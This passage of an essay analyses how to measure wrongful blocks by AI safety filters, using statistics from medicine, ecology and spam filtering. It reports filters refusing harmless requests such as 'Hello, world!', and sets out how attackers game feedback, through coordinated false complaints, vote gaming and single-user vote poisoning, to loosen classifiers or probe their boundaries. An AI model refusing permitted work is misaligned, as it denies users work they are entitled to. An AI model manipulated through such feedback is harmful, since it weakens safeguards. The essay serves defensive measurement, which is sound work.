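There is good reason to think the filter did change. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to use the release to test guardrails against cyberattacks. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes working on an internal software project with Opus 4.6 for a few weeks without trouble, then having every action blocked with Opus 4.7. Growth in the number of customers could explain a higher count of complaints on GitHub, but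 not this difference, because the user and the project stayed the same. However, this is one project, and the user couldn't switch back to Opus 4.6 to check.

In another Cursor thread, *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a user reports blocks on requests as simple as writing "Hello, world!". A count of Claude Code's GitHub issues would miss both threads, as well as almost everyone who uses Claude for something other than programming.

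The new guardrails and the before-and-after account make it likely that Opus 4.7's filter blocked more harmless coding requests than earlier ones had, but they don't show that it blocked twelve times as many. Anthropic could measure the difference by running the same sample of requests through the old and new filters, which removes any effect of user numbers or mood. An outsider could at least check whether unrelated complaints on the same GitHub page, such as reports of login problems, had risen by a similar factor.

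### What medicine and machine learning call the problem

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem, called verification bias, for decades. Doctors usually give a definitive test only to patients who already look ill, so researchers who judge a cheaper test by those patients alone can misjudge its accuracy. Machine-learning researchers use the term "selective labels" for data in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes and selective labels to 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues, and treats the two as closely related.

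With a safety filter, the missing label is whether a block was wrongful, and the company often learns this only if the user complains and a reviewer checks the block. Suppose the invented filter blocked 20,000 requests in the week, 10,000 of them wrongfully, and users also complained about 0.1% of the correct blocks. The company would receive 134 reports and find that 124 of them, or 93%, concerned wrongful blocks. It might conclude that nearly all of the filter's blocks were wrongful, although only half were.

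If the company makes no assumptions about the users who stayed silent, it can only say that the number of wrongful blocks lies between 124 and 19,990. The upper figure is all 20,000 blocks minus the ten that reviewers found to be correct. To get a single number from selective labels, a researcher has to assume more. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two conditions. Applied to filters, they are:

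- among blocks that look alike in the company's records, the reported ones are wrongful as often as the unreported ones;
- every kind of block has some chance of leading to a report.

The first condition fails if something outside the records affects both whether a block was wrongful and whether the user complained. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that researchers can adjust for such a factor only if they have recorded it. Permission to do the work is a plausible example. A security tester with a signed contract knows the block was a mistake and has a deadline, while an intruder who typed the same request has good reason to keep quiet.

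*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second condition is rarely reasonable, because some kinds of case never receive a label. For safety filters, these include blocks that nobody noticed and blocks in organisations that have switched off the feedback buttons, which produce no reports however many of them are wrongful.

### Weighting reports by the reporting rate

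The simplest correction reverses the formula. If the company knows a group's reporting rate, it can divide the group's reports by that rate:

estimated wrongful blocks = reports / reporting rate

Fourteen reports at 0.2% give 7,000 wrongful blocks, and health questions return to the top of the list.

The estimate depends heavily on the reporting rate. If the company wrongly believed that health users report 0.4% of wrongful blocks, it would estimate 3,500. Even with the correct rate, the estimate is imprecise because 14 is a small count. The usual 95% interval for a count of 14 is about 7.7 to 23.5, which corresponds to roughly 3,800 to 11,700 wrongful blocks. Corrections are therefore least reliable for the groups that report least, whose numbers most need correcting.

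Weighting by subject also doesn't correct for differences in how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to respond within a subject. Morandi and Viswanathan tested this on a public set of answers that GPT-4 had already scored. They hid the scores and simulated users who rated only some of the answers, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones within a subject. The true share of good answers was 62%, but the raw feedback gave 26%, and weighting each subject by its response rate raised this only to 38%.

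They attribute the remaining error to a lack of information. For each subject, the company can observe only the amount of feedback and the amount of positive feedback. It needs to know three numbers: the share of good answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Many combinations of these three fit the two observed numbers equally well.

Morandi and Viswanathan therefore assumed that about 7% of satisfied users use feedback buttons and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, with a wide margin around each figure. With these assumptions, the estimate rose to 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72% that contained the true value. But they had calibrated one of the assumptions on simulated data of the same kind, so the test was easier than a real deployment would be.

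Wrong assumptions about who responds can also make estimates worse. When the researchers made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to respond, the more elaborate model was off by 12.5 percentage points because it corrected for a bias that no longer existed, while simple weighting was off by only 0.2 points. All of these methods assume that the feedback is honest.

### Learning from repeated reports

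Liu, Bhandaram and Garg found a way to estimate cities' reporting rates from the complaints themselves. The first report about a fallen tree establishes that the problem exists. Every later report, until an inspector arrives, shows how readily people in that area report such a problem:

reporting rate = number of further reports / total time that the problems stayed open after the first report

A company could try this on faults that many users run into, such as a filter that blocks the word "hello". Suppose five such faults each stayed open for four days after the first complaint and drew ten further complaints in total. The five faults were open for a combined 20 days after their first complaints, so each drew one further complaint every two days on average. The company could then expect a similar fault to go unreported for two days on average.

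The method suits fallen trees better than most wrongful blocks. Anyone who passes a fallen tree can report it, but many blocked requests are private questions that only the person who asked can report. The reporting rate also depends on both how many people encounter a fault and how likely each is to report it, so a rare fault that users often report can look the same as a common one that they seldom report. Reports on a public page aren't independent either, because a user who sees the fault already listed may not report it.

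### Comparing two channels

If users can report blocks in two ways, the overlap between the channels gives another estimate. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, catch a second batch and see how many of those already have a mark. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, review the classical formula:

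estimated total = (cases in channel A × cases in channel B) / cases in both

Suppose users gave a thumbs-down after 400 wrongful blocks and filed a support ticket after 300, and that they did both for 12 of these blocks. The thumbs-down reports then cover 12 of the 300 blocks with tickets, or 4%. If they also cover 4% of all wrongful blocks, there were 400/0.04, or 10,000, wrongful blocks in total.

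This works only if the channels are independent, meaning that a user who presses the button is as likely as anyone else to write a ticket. The estimate is too low if keen users do both, because the overlap grows, and too high if people who write a ticket don't press the button.

Differences in reporting rates between groups can make the estimate far too low, even if the channels don't affect each other. Suppose each channel has reporting rates of 0.2% for health, 5% for biology and 3% for coding, with the same three groups as in the first example. Each channel then collects 124 cases, and about 4.3 appear in both on average. The formula gives 124 × 124 / 4.3, or roughly 3,600 wrongful blocks instead of 10,000, because most people with health questions use neither channel. Estimating each group separately would fix this in principle, but the expected overlap for health questions is only 0.028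 cases a week. In about 97 weeks out of 100, there would be no overlap and therefore no estimate for that group.

The company must also recognise the same block in both channels. It can do so with a request ID, like the one included in the complaint about "Hello, world!" on Cursor's forum. Matching is harder when Anthropic removes the user and customer IDs from business customers' thumbs feedback. Some pairs of channels can't overlap. Someone who uses Opus 4.7 only through Cursor has no Claude Code session to complain about, so the company would learn little about the total by comparing Cursor's forum with Claude Code's GitHub page.

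### Adding a random audit

A random audit, in which reviewers examine randomly chosen blocks whether or not anyone complained, doesn't depend on who chooses to report. Suppose reviewers judge 500 of the week's 20,000 blocks. On average they would find 250 wrongful ones: 175 on health, 25 on biology research and 50 on coding. The audit covers one block in 40, so multiplying by 40 gives estimated totals of 7,000, 1,000 and 2,000. The 95% interval for the health total runs from about 6,200 to 7,800, much narrower than the interval from weighting the 14 reports.

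The company can now calculate reporting rates as well. Fourteen reports from an estimated 7,000 wrongful blocks is a rate of 0.2%, which the company can use to weight reports in later weeks until a change in the notice or the mix of users makes it outdated. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes a similar approach by Agostini, Pierson and Garg, who combined about a million sparse but unbiased inspection ratings in New York with 9.6 million biased reports from residents.

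Epidemiologists call a random sample used like this an "anchor stream". It is drawn without regard to who complained, so it provides the independence that capture-recapture needs. But the classical formula works poorly when the overlap is small, and only about three of the 124 reported wrongful blocks would turn up among the 500 audited blocks. An overlap of two would give an estimate of 15,500 wrongful blocks, while an overlap of four would give 7,750.

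Doerfler and colleagues use a steadier estimator for cases like this one, in which one source records only confirmed cases and the random sample records both outcomes. The company counts its confirmed reports once and uses the audit only for the rest. If three of the 500 audited blocks were already confirmed reports and 247 of the other 497 were wrongful, the estimate is

124 + (247 / 497) × (20,000 − 124) ≈ 10,002

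*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) finds that combining the sources this way often gives a much more precise estimate than using the random sample alone. The gain here would be tiny, because users reported only 1.2% of the wrongful blocks. It would be larger for a product whose users reported a third of its wrongful blocks.

Reviewers should draw the audit sample after the reporting period ends, as *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends for voluntary disease testing, so that being selected can't influence who reports a block. For example, if a company wrote to the audited users during that period to ask about their work, the letter might prompt some of them to complain.

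The reviewers will also make mistakes. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) extends the anchor design to imperfect tests, and the basic correction is short:

true share = (observed share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If reviewers recognise 90% of wrongful blocks but also call 20% of correct blocks wrongful, they will label 55% of blocks wrongful when the true share is 50%. The company can calculate the true share if it knows both error rates. It may not know them for dual-use requests, because it would need to establish what many of the users were really doing.

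An audit also can't include requests that the company has no record of, so it misses customers with zero data retention unless they agree to share their text. Rare subjects may hardly appear unless auditors draw a separate random sample from each subject. People who have learned to avoid a subject are harder to include. If a nurse stops asking about drug overdoses after three wrongful blocks, both the complaints and the audit would show fewer wrongful blocks on that subject, even if the filter hadn't changed.

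## False complaints and organised manipulation

Some complaints about blocks are false, so a company that treats every complaint as proof of a wrongful block may loosen a filter that was working properly. Email providers have faced this problem for well over a decade, because spammers learned that they could mark their own messages as "not spam".

### Mistaken users and dishonest ones

Many people who complain about a correct block are sincere. A student may not know that the policy forbids questions about making a toxin but allows questions about how it works. A penetration tester may think a client's permission is enough, although the company blocks exploit development for everyone without verified access. These users have misunderstood the rules but aren't lying about who they are, so the company can respond by explaining the relevant rule. If many people complain about the same rule,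 the company may also want to reconsider it.

A dishonest reporter lies about the facts, such as the purpose of a request or the permission behind it, and may want:

- an account restored after a justified ban;
- a boundary moved, so that the filter passes a kind of request it now blocks;
- knowledge of where the boundary lies, which the company's answers may give away;
- reviewers swamped, so that they overlook something else or stop trusting complaints.

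Someone who wants an account back needs only one convincing appeal, so limiting the number of complaints won't stop them. Changing what the filter blocks, or overwhelming its reviewers, usually takes many complaints. Someone trying to find out what the filter allows needs replies to their appeals, but may not care whether any succeed.

Some people may also manipulate a filter to hurt others. Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, held design workshops with 18 people, including five content moderators, about a phone keyboard that would warn users before they sent abusive messages. One risk raised in the workshops was that some users would manipulate the underlying model to make its effects more harmful, or turn hateful messages into a game. The keyboard was imaginary, so the workshops show what participants could foresee,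 not how often such misuse happens.

Someone who files a false complaint about an AI filter needs a blocked request to complain about, and the complaint draws a reviewer's attention to that request and the account behind it. False votes on emails don't carry this risk. The risk is less of a deterrent if the attacker has hijacked someone else's account, or if the company separates feedback from accounts, as Anthropic does with business customers' thumbs feedback.

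### What false complaints do to the numbers

The hypothetical filter blocks 20,000 requests a week, 10,000 of them wrongfully, and users send 124 valid reports. Suppose they also send 60 complaints about correct blocks, instead of the ten assumed earlier. The company then receives 184 complaints, 67% of them valid. If an organised group adds 300 more complaints about correct blocks, the total rises to 484 and the valid share falls to 26%.

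The filter is as accurate as before, but the company may mistakenly loosen it because the number of complaints has more than doubled. It may also make the opposite mistake and stop reading complaints, if it looks at the share that are valid and decides that most are worthless.

The campaign also increases the time reviewers need to find each valid report, from about 15 minutes to 39, assuming each complaint takes ten minutes to review. If they have time to read only 184 of the 484 complaints, chosen at random, they will find about 47 of the valid ones on average and miss the other 77.

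A campaign can also change which subjects seem to need attention. Fifty of the 124 valid reports were about biology research. If all 300 coordinated complaints were about biology too, it would account for at least 72% of all complaints, even though it accounts for only 10% of the wrongful blocks.

A random audit is much harder to distort because auditors sample from all blocks, not from complaints. Even if the group had to send 300 extra prohibited requests to get blocks to complain about, the share of blocks that were wrongful would fall only from 50% to 49.3%.

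### Vote gaming in email

Webmail users can mark a message as spam, or mark one in the spam folder as "not spam", and many spam filters learn from these votes. "Not spam" votes resemble complaints about wrongful blocks, and they are rare. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, analysed 30 days of reports to a large email provider. Their sample contained about 1.5 million spam reports a day but only 30,000 "not spam" reports. An attacker therefore has far fewer honest votes to outnumber when marking spam as "not spam" than when reporting legitimate mail as spam.

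*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes a "vote gaming attack", in which spammers used bots to control large numbers of hijacked webmail accounts and vote "not spam" on the spam those accounts received. The votes led filters to label spam as legitimate, so the spammers could keep sending from the same internet addresses for longer. Using four months of voting data from a large webmail provider, the researchers detected 1.1 million potentially hijacked accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

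Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that Microsoft had sued Boris Mizhen and several of his companies for allegedly sending unwanted email to its customers and gaming its spam filters. An associate of Mizhen's argued that the messages weren't spam, because many users had moved them from their junk folders to their inboxes. According to Virus Bulletin, Mizhen was believed to have created those users' accounts for that purpose. If so, moving the messages could mislead the filter and give the sender an argument to use with Microsoft's staff.

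*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes advanced spammer groups that regularly tried to shift Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Attackers also used feedback against legitimate products. In 2017, a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down the CNN app in Google's and Apple's app stores.

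Companies can make similar mistakes without any attacker. Facebook used to disable an app automatically when negative feedback about it crossed a threshold. Vernal (2011) explained in *Using Feedback to Shape Distribution* that a change to the system gave certain kinds of feedback too much weight, and Facebook wrongly disabled some apps whose developers had built businesses on them.

### What has changed since

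Google seems to have made accounts harder to hijack. Virus Bulletin's *VB data supports Google's claim to having reduced compromised accounts* (2013) found that fewer than one in 4,800 Gmail messages in its feeds of legitimate email were spam, compared with about one in 115 from Yahoo and almost one in 325 from Hotmail. These figures measure spam, not votes, and Bursztein's examples show that organised voting was still going on five years later. By then, attackers could buy accounts on black markets. Bursztein attributes these markets largely to companies' limits on what each account could do.

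Gmail also stopped depending on any one classifier. By 2018 it combined a sender-reputation system with several kinds of classifier, so an attacker who misled one still had to get past the others.

Feedback can now affect more than a filter, because AI companies may also use it to train the main model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single ordinary user's votes can change how a language model answers everyone if its developer trains it on those votes. The experiments didn't test safety filters, but they suggest that even thousands of honest votes may not outweigh one dishonest user's.

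### Judging the request and ignoring the claim

The simplest defence is to use a complaint only to find the blocked request, then judge that request against the written policy. Even if 300 people complain that a request for ransomware instructions was blocked, the policy still forbids ransomware. The coordinated complaints in the example would take the company 50 hours to read, but they wouldn't change what the filter blocks. Bursztein similarly advises companies not to let feedback trigger penalties directly, and to check first whether it is authentic and whether other signals support it.

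This defence disadvantages honest users with dual-use requests, because the reviewer would ignore evidence such as a penetration tester's truthful statement about a signed contract. The company could ask for proof, but checking identities and permissions takes much longer than reading a request.

Judging each blocked request individually does not stop manipulation through true complaints. An organised group could report only real wrongful blocks, all from one narrow subject. The complaints would all pass review, but a classifier retrained on them might become too lenient on that subject. To prevent this, a company also has to limit how much of its evidence comes from any one source.

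### Limits on each account

Bursztein recommends preventing any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large fraction of a classifier's training data. One way to do this is to cap the number of examples from each account.

Suppose the company counts at most five complaints per account each week, and no honest user exceeds the cap. If all 300 coordinated complaints came from one account, only five would remain, and the valid share would recover from 26% to 66%. If they came from 300 accounts, the cap would remove none of them. A cap therefore mainly makes an attack harder by forcing the attacker to obtain more accounts, and identity checks can make it harder still.

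A cap can also shut out complaints from the people with the worst problem. The Cursor user who found every action blocked after moving to Opus 4.7 could have reached a limit of five complaints within minutes. Bursztein also suggests a gentler option, which is to give less weight to each further example from the same person. For instance, an account's second complaint could count half as much as its first, and its third one-third as much. Forty complaints would then count as about 4.3, so a persistent user would still have more influence than someone who complained once.

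The company can apply such limits to its statistics and training data while still answering every complaint. A harsher option is to stop handling complaints from people who often send unfounded ones, an approach EU law provides for on online platforms.

### Finding coordinated groups

Accounts that one person controls often behave alike, even if each stays below a limit. Ramachandran and colleagues used a clustering method, which groups similar accounts, and report that it was nearly ten times as effective as existing ones at finding bots that send spam from hijacked accounts.

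Even a low error rate can affect many people on a large service. If 0.17% is the share of honest accounts that the method wrongly flagged, it would flag 17,000 out of ten million honest accounts, but on average fewer than one of the 184 ordinary complainants in the example.

Complaints about AI filters could produce a much higher error rate, because a real fault makes honest people behave alike. When the filter blocked the word "hello", many users could have sent almost identical complaints on the same day. Users can also copy wording from a public GitHub thread, and a professional society might organise a campaign asking its members to report every wrongful block, in which all the complaints may be true.

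False reports may also come from real people with ordinary accounts. *Cybersecurity Misinformation Detection on Social Media* (2021) examined accusations on Twitter that particular websites were phishing, or trying to trick visitors into giving away passwords or other details. Some false accusations looked like campaigns, with 32 users posting 48 web addresses more than three times each. But when the researchers ran accounts through a bot-detection tool, it classified 139 as real and only two as bots.

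Coordinated complaints aren't independent of one another, but they may still be true. The company can therefore count a coordinated group as one complaint and check the underlying request once. In the example, this would leave 185 complaints, 67% of them valid. If the group were 300 honest users who had met the same fault, the company would still find the fault but would need another way to measure how widespread it is, such as the filter's logs.

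### Weighting reporters by past accuracy

A company can also give more weight to people whose earlier complaints were valid. Spam filters have worked this way for years. Cloudmark, an email-security company, says it filters mail for some 180 million people and tries to recognise new spam from the first few reports by rating the reputation of the people who report it.

Zheleva and colleagues published a detailed version of the idea. Each user has a trust score *T* between 0 and 1. The score rises when the user is among the first to report a message that other trusted users also call spam. It falls when the user votes "not spam" on a message that trusted users have called spam:

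- after a correct report, new *T* = *T* + *α*(1 − *T*);
- after an incorrect one, new *T* = *T* − *βT*.

Users gain trust slowly when *α* is small and lose it quickly when *β* is large. With *α* = 0.1, *β* = 0.9 and at most one reward a day, a new user needs 22 days of rewards to reach a score of 0.9. One mistake then cuts the score to about 0.09, and the user needs another 21 days of rewards to recover.

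The researchers simulated a service with 1,000 users, 15% of them malicious. The strict settings kept malicious users out of the trusted group but also excluded 22% of the honest users, who sometimes made mistakes. With lenient settings (*α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.1), every honest user earned trust, but malicious users made up 14% of the trusted group. The strict settings worked less well against patient attackers, who can earn trust by reporting correctly most of the time.

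On the provider's real data, 34,803 trusted users, fewer than 1% of its accounts, reported 43.8% of the known spam campaigns that its existing filter had missed. That figure counts a campaign as caught after one trusted report. Requiring several reports is safer, but the system then caught far fewer campaigns. The researchers couldn't measure how often trusted users would have reported legitimate mail as spam, because the data included no messages confirmed as legitimate.

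The method also relies on thousands of people receiving nearly the same email, so that their reports can be compared to find who agrees with whom. Most blocked AI requests have only one sender, so the company usually has to pay a reviewer to check whether a complaint was valid. Building each reporter's reputation therefore takes staff time.

### Where most people report once

Reputation is useful only if some people are consistently better reporters than others and the company can identify them. There is reason to doubt both. Freeman (2017), in *Can You Spot the Fakes?*, used LinkedIn members' flags on fake accounts to examine the limitations of user feedback on social networks. In a separate test described in CREST's *How do you decide that a social media profile is fake?*, 924 people judged whether profiles were real or fake and were right about half the time, no better than chance.

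Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues provide some contrary evidence in *Social Turing Tests*. They found that they could easily identify consistently accurate testers by giving them profiles whose status was already known. But someone who reports only one block has no track record to check.

A small calculation shows how little a single complaint reveals. Suppose the company starts each new reporter at the general rate of 67%, as if it had already seen three complaints from that person and two had been valid. Its estimate of the person's accuracy is then

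(2 + valid complaints) / (3 + all complaints)

One valid complaint raises the estimate of a reporter's reliability to 75%, and one invalid complaint lowers it to 50%. Ten valid complaints raise it to 92%, and ten invalid ones lower it to 15%. The company can learn a lot about frequent reporters, but it must treat an honest newcomer and an attacker's new account alike. If the 300 coordinated complaints came from 300 new accounts, reputation would not protect against them.

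However, the share of people who report only once can make this problem look worse than it is. *Evaluating the effectiveness of Phishing Reports on Twitter* (2021) studied 701 accounts that posted warnings about phishing sites. About 65% of them posted only one warning, but a single account supplied more than 48% of the reported web addresses, in 7,946 tweets. If each tweet reported one address, the accounts that posted once supplied under 3% of the total. A reputation system could therefore have had a record for the source of nearly every warning, but one account's errors could have affected nearly half the data.

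Complaints about AI filters are probably less concentrated than phishing reports, because people who look for phishing sites can report as many as they find, whereas most users can report only their own blocks. In the invented example, people with health questions report only 0.2% of wrongful blocks. If each met five wrongful blocks in a year, only about one in 25,000 would report more than once. A programmer who met 100 wrongful blocks and reported 3% of them would send three reports on average. Weighting reports by reputation would therefore give extra weight to programmers, who already send too large a share of the reports, and almost no extra weight to people with health questions.

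Honest people can also earn low scores. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day experiment in which people used a small social network and reported accounts they suspected of being bots. Weighting people by their measured accuracy worked better than counting reports. But native English speakers scored 0.516 on a measure that combines how many bots people found with how many of their accusations were right, while other participants scored 0.153. The researchers suggest that knowledge of American political topics may explain the gap. A company that weighted complaints in this way could discount whole groups of honest users. Only 86 of the 225 recruits participated actively, so the exact figures are uncertain.

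Simulations are more encouraging. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (2017) tested an algorithm that learns how accurately each user flags false news. The algorithm remained effective even when most users were adversaries, because it can treat a flag from someone who is reliably wrong as evidence that a story is true. But it needs the same people to keep flagging, so attackers can avoid it by using each account only once.

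Reporter reputation can help with a small group of frequent reporters, such as developers and security professionals, but not with most of the public. It does the least harm if the company uses it only to decide which complaints to read first, and sets aside some review time for a random sample of complaints from newcomers.

### Delays, batches and careful explanations

If a filter changed after every complaint, an attacker could see which complaints worked. A company can prevent this by collecting complaints and changing the filter at intervals. Waiting also gives staff time to notice an unusual surge in complaints and to compare the new filter with the old one on the same traffic, as Bursztein recommends.

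Honest users have to put up with known faults until the next update. Suppose a fault causes 500 wrongful blocks a week and the company updates its filter every four weeks. If the fault is discovered at a random point in that cycle, it will cause another 1,000 wrongful blocks on average before it is corrected. A sensible company would correct obvious faults, such as a block on "hello", without waiting for the next update, because doing so gives an attacker almost nothing.

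Explanations present a similar conflict. Bursztein advises companies to give people who probe a classifier as little feedback as possible, to delay it, and to avoid detailed error codes and confidence values. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit of information, while a two-decimal score from 0 to 1 conveys up to 6.7 bits. The score also shows whether a change in wording brought the request closer to passing.

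Users who get no explanation can't contest a decision properly, as sergeykomlev found when appealing against OpenAI's cyber-abuse warning. A company could tell users which request was flagged and under which rule, but withhold the filter's score and the words that raised it. An honest developer could then explain the relevant work, while an attacker would learn which request was flagged but not how to disguise the next one.

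## How a report is checked

A reviewer has to decide whether the policy allowed the blocked request and, if it did, why the filter blocked it. Reviewers get some of these decisions wrong, so a company needs to know how often they do.

### From a pile of reports to a decision

The hypothetical company receives 184 honestly filed reports in a week, 124 of them valid. Staff first remove duplicates, such as when a user presses thumbs-down and also writes to support about the same block. They can use the request ID to identify these. The company should still count the duplicates, because repeated reports help it estimate reporting rates.

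Next, staff group the reports by subject and filter version. Rules change between versions, as they did between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so reviewers need the rules that applied when the block happened. They also need to know which system blocked the request, which outsiders often can't tell. For example, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes refusals of ordinary exam questions on anatomy and physiology, but the researchers couldn't determine whether Anthropic's documented biology filter or something else had caused them.

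At ten minutes each, the 184 reports would take about 31 hours to review. If the company has time to review only 60, a simple random sample would include about five of the 14 valid reports on health. It can do better by reviewing every report in the small groups and a random share of the large ones, then scaling up the results for each large group, as in a random audit.

The reviewer then compares the request and everything else the filter read with the written policy, and writes down a provisional judgement without seeing the filter's score or the user's plea. Dual-use requests go to a specialist, who may also look at the user's explanation. Finally, the reviewer records one of five outcomes.

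| Outcome | When to record it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The policy allows the request, and the company did not intend to block it | A block on "hello" |
| Margin block | The policy allows the request, but the company chose to block that band | "What is protein?" at Fable 5's launch |
| Correct block | The policy forbids the request | Instructions for writing ransomware |
| Policy question | The policy is silent or contradictory, or the reviewer thinks the rule itself is wrong | A rule that stops routine virology |
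| Undecidable | The answer depends on facts that the reviewer doesn't have | A penetration test with no proof of permission |

A report is valid whether the block was a mistake or a deliberate margin block. To tell which it was, the reviewer needs the company's internal record of which harmless requests it had decided to block at the time of the block.

Reviewers can use the "policy question" label to record objections to a rule. Without it, a reviewer who thinks a rule is foolish might uphold reports about blocks that the policy requires, and engineers would then try to fix a classifier that was applying the policy correctly.

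Users may never learn which outcome applied to them. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, tanwe describes losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in security job candidates' résumés, which mentioned penetration testing and exploit development. OpenAI rejected the appeal with what tanwe took to be a form letter. Someone may still have read the appeal, but tanwe couldn't tell whether OpenAI had found a breach of policy, disbelieved the explanation or been unable to decide.

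### Why the text often can't settle a dual-use case

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that a request's text does not reliably show what the user intends. They tested two requests to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, download them and erase the access logs. The requests differed only in their opening words, but three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

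They therefore propose ignoring stated intent and judging the content on five properties:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out;
- how much harm the attack could do;
- how much technical expertise the answer contains;
- how much it would help defenders;
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing.

Scanning a private codebase for security flaws contributes little to an attack. Writing an exploit for each flaw contributes much more, and finding targets and running the exploits against them completes most of the attack. A reviewer can judge how much a request contributes without knowing anything about the user. This helps a company decide what to allow for everyone, but it can't establish whether a particular tester had a client's permission. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also split a job into small requests that each look minor.

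In biology, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this guesswork with a middle category. Experts wrote 542 test prompts, 149 of which cover dual-use research that a model should refuse for the general public but may answer for verified researchers. The reviewer of a report in this category has to check the user's status, which is easier to establish than the user's intentions. The right outcome also depends on the product. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) argues that a public assistant and a platform for verified life scientists should not have to meet the same standard, so a correct block on one could be a mistake on the other.

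When reviewers can get the missing fact, they can ask for evidence of it, such as a signed contract or a laboratory's approval. They can also refer the user to verified access. If neither works, they should leave the case marked undecidable.

Some procedures hide such cases. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) used five AI judges to sort 3,133 prompts into requests for code and requests for knowledge. The judges were unanimous on 2,170, and a majority vote settled the rest. Five votes on two labels always produce a majority, so a three-to-two split looks as definite in the final data as a unanimous vote. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), by contrast, let people choose "uncertain" when rating whether an answer was unsafe, and excluded those ratings from its calculation of agreement.

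How the company counts undecidable reports can greatly change the share found valid. Suppose reviewers called 100 of the 184 reports valid, 50 invalid and 34 undecidable. The valid share would be 54% if the company counted the undecidable reports as invalid, 73% if it counted them as valid and 67% if it left them out. Leaving them out also removes mostly security and biology reports, so the company should publish, or at least record, the number of undecidable reports for each subject.

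### How often reviewers agree

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, written *κ*, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A *κ* of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

People agree almost perfectly when the question is simple. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, two people judged whether a model had refused a request and gave the same answer for 183 of 185 responses (*κ* = 0.95). Deciding what a model should have done is harder. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people chose between allowing, warning, sending for review and refusing, and they agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 labels.

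Reports of wrongful blocks probably contain many borderline requests, and agreement on these is even lower. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) selected prompts that an automated classifier had rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. People who judged the text alone reached a *κ* of 0.55, close to the 0.50 that *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) gives for sorting posts into hateful, offensive and neutral. Their labels matched the dataset's original labels for only 72% of prompts.

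People also disagree about the reasons for refusals. When annotators for *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorted refusals into 13 categories, they all agreed in 27% of cases and split across four or more categories in 10%. A company can therefore expect its reviewers to agree more often on whether a block was wrongful than on which of the five outcomes to record.

Specialists don't necessarily agree with each other either. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers to assess up to four real student projects each. The reviewers' ratings of some projects covered four points of a five-point scale of dual-use risk, and they also disagreed about what precautions to require. They worked alone, whereas institutions normally assess such projects in groups. But if individuals differ this much,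 two small groups could easily reach opposite decisions on the same case.

A detailed rubric probably helps. In *SciHazard* (2026), experts rated the danger of 360 scientific queries using explicit definitions of each level, and the consensus of three AI models using the same definitions matched the experts' ratings 91% of the time. Marshall and colleagues left a prompt out of their test set if experts didn't reach consensus on it, but a company can't discard a user's report for that reason.

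### Bias towards the first decision

A second reviewer is a weaker check after seeing the first one's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied over 1.1 million women in England whose mammograms two readers had examined. At first screenings, when the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. Screening centres chose their own procedures, so other differences between centres may explain part of the gap.

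The effect may be much larger in forensic work. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a study of firearm examinations in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status.

Even an independent second review misses some errors. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, examiners wrongly ruled out 8.8% of true matches. The researchers estimate that a second examiner working independently would repeat 19% of these errors. That figure would be only about 9% if the two examiners' errors were unrelated, so some fingerprints were probably hard for everyone. When the original examiners looked again months later, they repeated about 30% of their errors, which suggests that a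 company should give a second review to a different person.

Hiding the filter's score doesn't fully remove the bias, because reviewers know that the filter blocked every request in their queue. To reduce the bias further, the company can mix in requests that specialists have already settled, including some that the filter passed. It can also use these requests to test each reviewer's accuracy.

### Correcting for reviewer error

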